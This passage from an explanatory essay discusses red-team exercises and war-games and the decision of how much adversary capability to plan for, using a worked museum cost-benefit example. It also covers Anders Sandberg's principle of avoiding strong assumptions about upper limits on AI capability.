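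Red's victory is also limited evidence, because it came from one run of an imperfect simulation and Van Riper distrusted the new ideas before he started. It shows that Blue was unprepared for this kind of attack, but not how often such an attack would work in a real war. Blue's commander, General B. B. Bell, accepted that he had suffered a disaster and later set up at least 20 red teams.

Sponsors had set aside such findings before. U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments* (2002) recalls that Japanese officers war-gamed the Battle of Midway before fighting it in 1942. Several of their carriers sank in the game, but the umpires cancelled the sinkings to avoid offending their superiors. A red team therefore needs someone with the authority to act on its findings, preferably someone whose own plans are not being tested.

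### Compare the cost of precaution with the loss

None of these methods tells an observer exactly how clever his opponent is, so he still has to decide how much cleverness to prepare for. A precaution is worth buying, on average, if it costs less than

probability of the attack × share of attacks it stops × size of the loss.

Suppose a museum owns a painting worth £5 million, and thinks there is a 2% chance each year that a thief clever enough to defeat its locks will try to steal it. It is considering two precautions:

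| | Better locks | Closing the gallery |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | £20,000 | £400,000 |
| Share of such thefts stopped | 50% | 95% |
| Average yearly saving at 2% | £50,000 | £95,000 |
| Saving if the thief is certain to come | £2.5 million | £4.75 million |
| Probability at which it pays for itself | 0.8% | 8.4% |

The museum should buy the locks and keep the gallery open. If it assumed that no such thief existed, it would not buy the locks, and if it assumed that one was certain to come, it would close the gallery. The last row is often the most useful because the museum doesn't need an exact probability. It only needs to judge whether the chance is between 0.8% and 8.4%.

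### Should one assume no ceiling?

In *The capability caution principle and the principle of maximal awkwardness*, the researcher Anders Sandberg recommends a more cautious rule, that designers should plan for the most awkward possibility. He starts from the principle, held by the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of AI, that people should avoid strong assumptions about upper limits on what future AI can do, since experts disagree. Someone who designs a cipher, he says, should imagine an adversary with a better mind and better computers, and someone who tests a new explosive should stand as far away as possible. His reason is the size of the loss, not its probability. He argues that being unsure about a danger doesn't justify ignoring it, and that people who want to ignore it need good reasons to think it unlikely.

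This advice is easy to follow with ciphers because each additional bit in a key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. A designer who wants to allow for computers a million times faster than he expects needs only about 20 more bits. He still assumes some limit on the attacker's computing power, because an attacker with unlimited power could try every key.

Elsewhere the rule can be hard to follow. A tester who stands as far as possible from an explosive will not see the explosion. If the museum assumes an opponent with no limits, it has no reason to buy new locks, because he would defeat them as easily as the old ones. A failed search for him also could not be evidence that he doesn't exist, since he could evade any search. Overestimates can cause as much trouble as underestimates, as they did with Iraq's weapons, so a government still has to compare probabilities.

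Sandberg accepts part of this. He says that designers shouldn't assume very high limits either when their safety depends on that assumption, such as when they trust one clever AI to monitor another. He also says that people can ignore some risks if they have evidence that these are small enough.

An observer who uses graded estimates may still be badly wrong about the probability, but he can include that doubt in the estimate. Suppose the museum thinks the true chance of a clever thief could equally well be 0.2%, 2% or 20%. The average is 7.4% rather than 2%, because 20% is much further above 2% than 0.2% is below it. Closing the gallery is still not quite justified, but it would be if the painting were worth £6 million.
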